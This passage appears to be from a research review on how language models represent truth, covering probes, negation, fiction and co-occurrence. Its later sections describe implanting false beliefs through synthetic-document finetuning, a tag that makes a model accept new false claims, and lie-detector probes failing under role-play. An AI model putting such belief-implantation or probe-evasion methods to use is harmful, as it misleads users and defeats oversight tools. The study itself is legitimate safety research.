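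They tested this by finetuning Alpaca, a small chat model, on truthful answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. The share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 32 to 58 percent, as rated by the researchers. Finetuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 7 percent. Finetuning on ordinary question-and-answer data did not raise the share, so the gain didn't come from practice with the format.

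As in the study by Raza and colleagues, a habit of denying claims could explain some of the gain, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful finetuning raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. Untruthful finetuning lowered it to 31 percent. The model could clearly switch to giving false answers in general, but the evidence that it could switch to giving true ones is weaker.

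To connect this behavior with the training text, the researchers trained small models from scratch on equations in an invented arithmetic, each beginning with the name of its source. Every operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. In one version, some sources used the true meaning of each operator at least 80 percent of the time and others at most 20 percent. In the other, each source was truthful about some operators but not others.

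The models then had to predict how a source would use an operator they had never seen it use. In the first version, they predicted that truthful sources would stay truthful and untruthful ones would stay untruthful. In the second, their predictions did not follow this pattern. One source had been truthful about all three operators it had used, but the models predicted that it would be wrong about the fourth, because the most similar source was wrong about that operator.

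This shows that a model can extend a source's reliability to new subjects if reliable sources form a group. However, the "true" meanings were true only because the researchers had picked them. If they had swapped the labels, the equations would have been of the same kind, with each group using its own set of meanings. The model learned which sources agree with one another, but nothing in the text showed which group was right.

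Joshi and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a model could use the small number of statements labelled by fact-checking sites to group the rest. If a model already separates two groups of sources, a few hundred refutations could be enough for it to connect one group with the word "false", including for claims that no fact-checker has examined. Nobody tested this in the arithmetic experiments, although adding a few labelled equations would have been easy.

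### True statements near true ones

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) showed that a model can learn a truth direction without any clues from style or named sources. The paper starts from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who has just written that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

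In their artificial data, every example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. An example might read "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British", with each phrase counting as one token. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are picked at random from the set of all attributes, $A$. Whether an example is true or random is not labelled, but it affects both attributes.

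Suppose a model has memorized the correct attributes but ignores this hidden fact. It should then give the correct second attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spread the rest evenly. Measured in bits, its loss is $-\log_2 \rho$ on true examples and $\log_2 |A| - \log_2(1-\rho)$ on random ones. A model that uses the first attribute to tell which kind of example it is reading has a loss of zero on true examples and $\log_2 |A|$ on random ones. When the set of attributes is large, the average saving is

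$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

If half of the examples are true, the model saves one bit per example. If 99 percent are true, it saves about 0.08 bits, nearly all of it on the rare random examples. With 512 attributes, a model that always gives the true attribute a probability of about 0.99 gives each wrong attribute about 0.01/512, so its loss on a random example is 15.6 bits. A model that detects the first error gives each attribute 1/512, which reduces the loss to 9 bits. This saving of 6.6 bits occurs once in a hundred examples, so it averages 0.066 bits per example. Slightly greater confidence on the true examples accounts for the rest of the 0.08 bits.

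### How a small model detects a mismatch

The researchers first studied a transformer (the standard design for language models) with only one layer. The layer adds up information from all the tokens so far. To detect an error, the model has to compare the attribute in the text with the one it has memorized.

It does so by cancellation. The token for France adds a component for "Paris", the expected attribute, and subtracts one for "France". An attribute does the reverse, so "Paris" subtracts "Paris" and adds "France". If the text says that the capital of France is Paris, everything cancels. If it says Rome, the sum is

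$$\text{Paris} - \text{France} + \text{Italy} - \text{Rome}$$

and nothing cancels. If each component has length one and they are all at right angles, this leftover has a squared length of four, compared with zero for the true statement. A false statement thus makes the model's internal vector longer.

The next step, layer normalization, rescales every vector to the same length. After a false statement, the leftover takes up part of that length, so the component for the next correct answer shrinks. The leftover also contains "Paris", which now competes with "British" as an answer about Churchill. The model therefore, appropriately, assigns its answer a lower probability. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in this simplified model, a straight boundary separates true from false statements at the first attribute only after the rescaling.

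When they trained all the model's parameters on 512 subjects, with 99 percent of the examples true, it learned in two phases. It memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, and then predicted the correct second attribute whatever came before. The second phase came after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, when a probe could suddenly separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the model stopped predicting the correct second attribute when the first was false. This order makes sense, because a model can't detect that "Rome" is wrong until it has learned to predict "Paris".

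The truth direction appeared later when errors were rarer. It still appeared when only one example in a thousand was random, but never when all of them were true. Checking statements does not improve a model's predictions if all of them are true, and the fully trained model learned to ignore the first statement. It therefore needed some false text to learn to recognize falsehood, but that text did not need labels. The simplified model, which always had to take in every token equally, could learn the distinction even without errors.

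### Checks on larger models

The researchers repeated the experiment with short English sentences, such as statements about where people worked. They paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, and trained transformers of two to nine layers. The models again memorized the facts first and separated true from false later. This shows that the mechanism isn't limited to four-token examples, but the researchers had built this pairing into the text.

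Pretrained models are a better test of whether the account describes what happens in practice. Llama-3-8B was about 4.6 times less likely to give the correct answer to a question about someone's language after false statements of the same kind than after true ones. The model's truth direction affects these predictions: when the researchers shifted its activations along that direction, the correct answer tended to become more likely again, even after false statements.

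The drop may have another explanation: after several wrong answers in a row, a model may continue that pattern as it would any other pattern in a prompt. It could have learned to do this without training on documents in which false claims cluster. The result fits the co-occurrence hypothesis but doesn't show that co-occurrence produced the truth direction.

Ravfogel and colleagues also measured how often versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in pretraining completed a fact correctly, and how well a probe could classify the preceding statements as true or false. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

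| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 0.82 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Both rise together, without the long delay seen in the small model. The researchers suggest that a real model keeps encountering new facts, so it is still memorizing some while it learns to check others. They also found no sign that layer normalization creates the distinction in Pythia, where it emerges gradually over many layers. The small model therefore proves that unlabelled text can produce a truth direction, but it probably does not describe how large models acquire theirs.

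### Clustered falsehoods or clustered denials?

The account also depends on false statements occurring together in real text. To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of documents in which annotators had judged whether each event mentioned was a fact. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09 percent were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same document would both be certain-false about 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was about twice that, 0.09 percent.

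An event is labelled certain-false if the text says that it did not happen, so the label doesn't mean that the text is wrong. In "The garrison surrendered without fighting", the fighting is certain-false, although the sentence may be accurate. *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the collection, reports that annotators were told to rely only on the text and ignore anything else they knew. If a document wrongly reported that a battle took place, the battle would therefore count as a fact.

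The figure therefore measures how denials cluster. An accurate article about a cancelled festival might mention a concert, a parade and a fireworks display that never happened, which gives three certain-false events and no false statements. The figure is not evidence that false statements occur together, and Ravfogel and colleagues were mistaken to present it as such.

Even taken at face value, the clustering is weak. One certain-false event raises the chance that another event in the document is certain-false from 2.1 to about 4.3 percent, whereas in the artificial data one false attribute means the other is random too. By the same calculation, knowing one label would reduce a model's loss on the next by about 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.15 bits if the labels always matched. A long document would provide more evidence than a single pair, but the incentive would still be much smaller than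 in the experiments.

Even so, the hypothesis could well be true. A site that promotes one conspiracy theory usually promotes several, and an encyclopedia gets most things right. Testing the hypothesis would require checking the claims in a large sample of documents against outside sources and counting how often errors occur in the same document.

Refutations are an exception to the pattern, because they put a false claim next to a true one. On a page of myths and facts, a model that expected more falsehoods after the first myth would predict the correction badly. It would have to learn that "This is false" or "Fact:" signals a switch from false to true. Such markers could help a model use its distinction between true and false, but refutations would also weaken the co-occurrence that is supposed to create that distinction.

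### True or merely frequent

In the artificial data, the true attribute is the one that most often follows its subject. This holds even when only half of the examples are true, because "Paris" then follows "France's capital" about half of the time, while each wrong answer follows it only about once in a thousand times. If "Rome" followed it in nearly every example, the same mechanism would classify "Paris" as false. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that truth in their model means frequency, so the mechanism would classify a popular myth as true whenever the myth appears more often than the truth in the training text.

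In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) removed this advantage by making right and wrong answers equally frequent. He trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong ones that could have been generated. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a probability of 50 percent.

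When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59.0 percent. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, it gave them 48.8 percent, slightly under half because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Larger models, up to three billion parameters, showed the same contrast. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solutions in this test, though the measure is biased against them.

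Krestnikov concludes that the training objective contains no "truth compass". Models prefer correct answers to random errors because they can't predict the errors from the problem, but a consistent false rule is as easy to learn as the true one. He can't explain the one exception, a false rule that made only the first multiplication in a solution wrong. In a test with Wikipedia paragraphs, he replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text did not prefer the original.

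The errors in Ravfogel and colleagues' data were random, which is the easier case. Real misconceptions are more like the consistent false rule. People who are wrong about the capital of Australia mostly say Sydney, and people who believe the Earth is flat have worked out what that implies for maps and horizons. A model could learn such a set of beliefs as a second, equally orderly account of the world. It would then need some other basis for favoring the true account, such as frequency, agreement with facts it can check, or statements in the text that the other account is false.

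A model could also learn to switch between the two accounts depending on the speaker. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many probes meant to detect falsehoods fail when a model plays someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist.

### Whether bad text sharpens the distinction

If a model needs some false text to learn what falsehood is, removing unreliable text from pretraining data might make the model worse at recognizing such text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports a similar effect with toxic text. Filtering it out made a model less likely to produce toxic text but also less able to identify it.

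Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, reasoned that a model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features must share directions. In a very small model, they found that a feature overlapped less with others as it became more common in the training data. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated features, in which case suppressing it will damage those features too.

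They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on the same 20 billion tokens of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from the message board 4chan, from none to 25 percent of the total. Probes for toxicity were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model with the most 4chan text than in the one with none. The difference is small, but the number of components with especially accurate probes also grew.

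The larger effect appeared when the researchers tried to make the models less toxic by shifting their activations away from the toxic direction, a technique called steering. The table shows how toxic the models' responses to one set of prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Pretraining text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
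| With 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

Without steering, the model that had trained on 4chan was more toxic than the one that had not. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the other model was with strong steering, and it lost less of its ability to predict ordinary text. Direct preference optimization also worked better on it, lowering toxicity to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the other model. Steering became less effective again when 4chan text made up more than 10 percent of the training data.

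None of the 4chan text had labels, but the researchers needed labelled examples afterward to find the direction along which to steer. This suggests that a model can learn the distinction from unlabelled text, and that a much smaller number of labels is then enough to identify which side to avoid. Li and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one that puts a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before toxic text in pretraining, and "This is a non-toxic post" before the rest. Toxicity was 19.0 when the prompt began with the second sentence, so labels in the text can work too, at least if the prompt repeats them.

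Falsehood may not behave the same way. A model can detect much toxic language by its vocabulary, but no word in "The capital of Australia is Sydney" marks it as false, and only a model that already predicts "Canberra" can detect the error. The added text also came only from 4chan, which has a distinctive style, so the models may have learned partly to recognize 4chan. A comparable test for truth would keep the accurate text constant, add different amounts of false text in the same style, and measure how well the model separates true from false and how many of the false claims it repeats.

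## What models represent about negated, fictional and implanted claims

A model that separates true statements from false ones could still misjudge a denial. "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" contains every word of the myth that it is visible, and a model that mainly registers which things are associated might treat the denial and the myth alike. To investigate this, researchers have trained probes on negated statements. They have also probed statements from fiction and false claims that they had trained a model to repeat.

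### How a probe works

To build a probe for truth, researchers run true and false statements through a model and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last token, when the model has processed the whole statement. In Llama-3.1-8B these activations are a list of 4,096 numbers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average over the training statements, which leaves $\tilde{h}$, and then fit the formula

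$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\tilde{h}}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of 4,096 weights. Fitting adjusts these weights until the probe gives true statements high probabilities and false ones low probabilities, while the model stays unchanged. The fitted $w$ is the truth direction. If there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, a statement with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would score 2.5, and the probe would give it a 92 percent probability of being true.

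A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't represent the property the probe is meant to detect. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe with 4,096 weights on 1,116 statements about cities. It could have fitted those statements perfectly even if their labels had been random, so only its results on new statements count as evidence. A statement's wording may also be enough to predict its label, which is why some researchers compare probes with classifiers that use only the words.

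If a probe passes these checks, the activations contain information that correlates with truth, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers shift the activations along $w$ while the model is answering and see whether the answers change. Neither test shows that the model believes a statement in the sense of giving answers consistent with it in many settings.

### Early probes and the word "not"

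In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to separate true from false statements using a language model's activations, and Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to do it without labels. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported that a linear probe was enough, and that truth directions carried over to new topics and sentence forms. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated statements.

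| Statement | City and country match | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | no | yes |

The last two columns are identical for the plain statements, so a probe trained only on those statements could learn either column. If it learns the match, it will get every negated statement wrong.

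Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models have both a direction that reverses when a statement contains "not" and a general one that follows truth in either case. Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between them depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on plain statements were almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, where guessing scores 0.5, so they had nearly every statement the wrong way round. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds. At layer 7, the direction that reverses accounted for about 38 percent of the variation connected with truth and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 percent, and in later layers the general direction accounted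 for more. This model apparently first registers whether the city and country match, then applies the "not" a few layers later.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) finds a similar problem with numbers. A classifier given only the words was trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. It got every one wrong, as expected if it had learned which pairs of numbers go with "true". Marks and Tegmark's probes got 7 percent right for a 13-billion-parameter model and 55 percent for a 70-billion-parameter model. When the training included both kinds of statement, the probes got 97 percent right on an unrelated set about Spanish translations, compared with 49 percent for the words-only classifier. A probe is therefore much more likely to find truth if its training statements include opposites.

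Even then, there may be no single truth direction. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. It scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The truth direction also changed when the prompt asked whether a simple fact was correct. It was almost at right angles to the direction for the same fact without the question. A sentence placed before a claim can therefore change how the model represents the claim's truth, at least while that sentence is in the prompt.

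### Two base models that ignored the "not"

In *Represented but misread* (2026), Jochen Laubrock compared what models represent with what they answer. He tested six base models (models that have only been pretrained) with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their chat versions. One test had 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and its false counterpart. Laubrock asked each model whether a statement was true or false and compared the probabilities it gave the two answers.

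He measured performance with $d'$, a sensitivity index from psychology. It is zero for guessing, 4.54 for a perfect score on this test, and negative when false statements tend to score higher than true ones. The table gives the results for two models before and after supervised finetuning, the first stage of chat training, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations.

| How well true and false negated statements separate ($d'$) | OLMo 2, before | OLMo 2, after | Apertus 1.5, before | Apertus 1.5, after |
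|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on plain statements | −1.28 | 0.69 | −1.43 | 3.05 |
| Probe trained on negated statements | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| The model's own answers | 0.80 | 3.36 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

Before finetuning, the probes trained on plain statements ranked a true negated statement above a false one only 18 percent of the time in OLMo 2 and 16 percent in Apertus. The probes' direction tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". The models' own answers were also poor, and Apertus's were worse than guessing.

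Every statement in the second row's set contains "not", so a probe could get all of them right by detecting whether the city and country match and reversing the answer. The perfect scores therefore don't establish Laubrock's claim that the base models had already combined the fact with the negation and merely failed to use the result. A better test is whether one linear probe works on plain and negated statements together, because no straight boundary can sort the four sentences about Paris using only the match and the presence of "not". Apertus came close to passing such a test after finetuning, when the probe trained on plain statements also worked on most negated ones. Before finetuning, these two models may not have represented the truth of negated statements at all.

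Another of Laubrock's experiments supports this reading for OLMo 2. He ran the base model but replaced its layer 12 activations for the words of the statement with those of the finetuned model. This alone produced 82 percent of the improvement in the answers, so finetuning had changed how the model represents a negated statement. In Apertus the same replacement produced at most 23 percent, and most of the improvement came from the words after the statement, where the model prepares its answer.

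Laubrock also tested whether the models use the direction that separates true from false negated statements. Shifting the activations along it moved the answers of both finetuned models the right way. In the base models, these shifts had no more effect than shifts along comparison directions.

Pretraining can be enough to learn negation, since the base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged the negated statements perfectly. Apertus 1.5 is at least as recent as Qwen3, so age doesn't explain the difference. It may be that the pretraining text of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 contained more questions with labeled answers. Laubrock found such questions in the finetuning data of the two models that improved. OLMo 2's data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, and he estimates that Apertus's contained about 2,300. This fits the idea that labeled judgments taught the models to apply "not",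 but he notes that the counts alone can't establish it.

### Answering a negated question

Chat models that judge a denial correctly can still fail to act on one. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then the same questions with "not" or a similar expression. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model. The rate was about 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. These rates probably overstate how often models misunderstand ordinary denials, because "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question and a model might take the "not" for a slip.

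The researchers also studied cases in which models did change their answers. In Gemma 3-12B, adding the negation shifted the activations at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction whatever the question was about. Subtracting this shift restored the model's original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases. When the original answer was "Madrid", for example, the shift weakened the parts of the model that retrieve it, strengthened the information that the answer should be a city, and promoted a favored alternative such as "Paris".

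Yoon and colleagues conclude that the models suppress the original answer without using it to work out what to exclude. Suppression fails more often when the model is more confident in that answer. If the same is true of popular myths, denials will be least effective against the myths a model has learned best. This is a conjecture, because the original answers in the study were correct and the negation was always in the prompt.

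### Truth inside a story

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well truth directions found with one kind of truth work on others. They collected empirical facts, logical statements, ethical judgments, facts from fiction and statements that are true by definition. Among the statements about fiction, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true and "Captain America's real name is Tony Stark" as false. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five kinds also worked well on the others.

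A probe trained on facts about the real world can therefore separate true statements about a story from false ones. But the score only compares statements within each set, so a high score doesn't show that the model confuses fiction with fact. For example, a probe might give real facts a value of 5, real falsehoods −5, facts from a story −1 and errors about the story −3. It would rank every true statement above every false one within each set, even though it gives every statement about the story a negative value, on the false side. To find out whether a model represents fiction as untrue, researchers would have to compare the values for "Frodo carried the One Ring" and "Paris is the capital of France".

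Ying and colleagues also showed that the directions for different kinds of truth overlap only partly. After they removed all the information that a linear probe could use to recognize one kind of truth, new probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own kind. They also found directions that worked for all kinds, but the model did not seem to rely on these for its answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the activations along a general direction made correct answers to factual questions less likely relative to wrong ones, while shifting them along most directions specific to one kind of statement made correct answers more likely. Both effects changed the ratio between the two probabilities by only 5 to 7 percent on average.

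One of their tests used a prompt that resembles a fiction marker, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by a true or false statement. The researchers counted a true statement as the lie, because the user had asked for falsehoods. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore score close to 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation would score close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably. The instruction evidently changed how the model represented the statement, but didn't simply reverse true and false.

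Invented statements in a prompt can also make models stop calling real facts true. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2026) used familiar fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and statements about things they had made up ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They put 100 statements of one kind into a prompt and asked 21 models whether a real fact was true, false or neither. They then counted the facts that each model had previously called true but no longer did.

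| Statements in the prompt | Facts about cities no longer accepted | Word definitions no longer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Invented, with the letter patterns of real statements | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with the letter patterns of fiction | 53% | 67% |

These are medians across the models. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar statements make beliefs less stable. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Seeing 100 statements about cities that don't exist gives a model some evidence that the next city doesn't exist either, whereas it can treat Bikini Bottom as a special case.

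The researchers compared this with a second test, in which they relabeled the fictional or invented statements as true and retrained a probe. The new probe rejected at most 8 percent of the real facts that the old one had accepted. Relabeling moves only the probe's boundary and leaves the model's activations unchanged, although the researchers present the two tests as two ways of making the same change. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that a model's internal representation of truth stays stable when its answers change.

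### Claims implanted by training

Slocum and colleagues used probes to study how models represent false claims after synthetic document finetuning. They trained each probe on 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions. Then they gave it one true and one false answer about the implanted subject, such as that cakes bake at 350°F and that they bake at 450°F. They counted an implantation as successful only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

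Most of the claims passed this test, except for the most blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. But claims that researchers put only in the prompt, without finetuning, passed about as often, and models gave those up quite easily when someone argued against them. So even if a probe classifies a claim as true, that isn't enough to show that the model believes it. The model may only be treating the claim as true at the moment.

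In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that could identify the implanted falsehoods. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about 20 false claims and 20 true ones. The test also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. They included the implanted true claims to keep the probe from simply recognizing machine-written documents, since a probe that did so would have rejected those claims too.

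The probe detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. It missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. This matches the pattern in the models' answers. The model has no other account of the later events to compare the claims with.

The claims that the probe did expose are harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues found that such a probe responded to signs of falsehood, but also to hypothetical scenarios and anything unusual. The synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have relied on those words. If so, it may have exposed claims that the model represented as surprising but still accepted.

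*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that training almost removed one model's internal signal of falsity. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents covering up to 10,000 false claims. Before each document, they put its claim inside a tag labeled "facts". They also included some true claims so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. When they later put new false claims inside the tag, the model treated them as true in 86 percent of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9 percent before training.

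The researchers used a Jacobian lens rather than a trained probe. The lens translates the activations at a middle layer into the words they would make more likely in the output. The researchers measured how strongly words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while the model answered. In the original model, a false claim in the tag raised this signal well above its usual level. After training, the signal was close to zero, about the same as for true claims. The signal for false statements outside the tag was also lower than before training.

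This is good evidence that the model no longer represented the claims as false in the way the original model did. It is weaker evidence that the model had no representation of their falsity, because the researchers fitted the lens to the original model, and it could have missed the information if training moved it to a different direction. The belief also had limits. When a user pushed back, the model defended the claims less well than models trained on documents about a single claim.

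Unlike a refutation, the tag marks a claim as something to accept. But the result shows that a model can learn a marker's effect from thousands of claims and apply it to new ones. Using the tag improved the model's predictions during training because each document continued as if the tagged claim were true. A warning might likewise work better than it did in the finetuning runs on a single claim if it appeared with thousands of different claims and the text that followed treated them as false. However, the tag was still in the prompt when the model answered, and a refutation from pretraining would not be.

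The same researchers found that models finetuned on documents about a single false claim became worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones, while the model trained with tags kept most of this ability. They tested this by asking models whether things like Hogwarts were real or fictional and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. Training on text that presents an invention as fact may therefore weaken a model's ability to tell what is real beyond the claim itself.

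### Removing refutations from pretraining

None of these results shows what part refutations played in creating the distinction between true and false. Probes are applied to finished models, and the same distinction could have come from refutations, from true statements appearing near other true ones, or from labeled judgments in later training. The results do suggest separating three possible effects of a refutation, which could help create the distinction, connect an existing distinction with words like "false", or change only what the model represents about the refuted claim.

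A model may need few examples to learn to put into words a distinction it already represents. Laubrock finetuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a news article. On new news articles, its $d'$ was 4.28, compared with 0.13 when the training labels were random. The base model already represented the difference, and the labels taught it to answer accordingly. But on short chat messages, the model trained on correct labels did worse than guessing ($d' = -0.58$), because different features distinguish AI text there. Refutations of medical myths might similarly teach a model to reject claims that sound like medical myths, without helping it reject other kinds of false claims.

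To measure what refutations contribute, researchers would have to pretrain models on versions of the same texts with and without them, then probe each model. The first version would keep every refutation. The second would replace each one with a plain statement of the truth, such as "No building is visible to the naked eye from the Moon". The third would replace each one with a neutral mention, such as "Visitors often ask whether the wall is visible from the Moon", which keeps the words of the myth without saying whether it is true. All versions would have to keep ordinary negations like "She did not come", or the models might never learn what "not" means.

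The researchers would train a separate probe for each model on plain and negated statements together, then test it on myths that the original text refutes and on false claims that the text never mentions. They would also ask each model whether the statements are true. The effects of removing the refutations should depend on what the refutations do.

| What refutations do | Probe, unmentioned claims | Probe, refuted myths | Answers to "true or false?" |
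|---|---|---|---|
| Help create the distinction | worse | worse | worse |
| Connect it with words like "false" | unchanged | unchanged | worse |
| Affect only the claims they mention | unchanged | worse | worse for those myths |
| Nothing | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

The tests would have to come before any chat training, because a few thousand labeled judgments in the finetuning data could hide the difference. The models would also have to be fairly large, since the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus still judged negated statements badly at 7 and 8 billion parameters. Continuing to pretrain an existing model on the different texts would take less compute. But that model would already have trained on refutations, so the experiment could show only whether more refutations sharpen the distinction, not whether the model needed them to form it.
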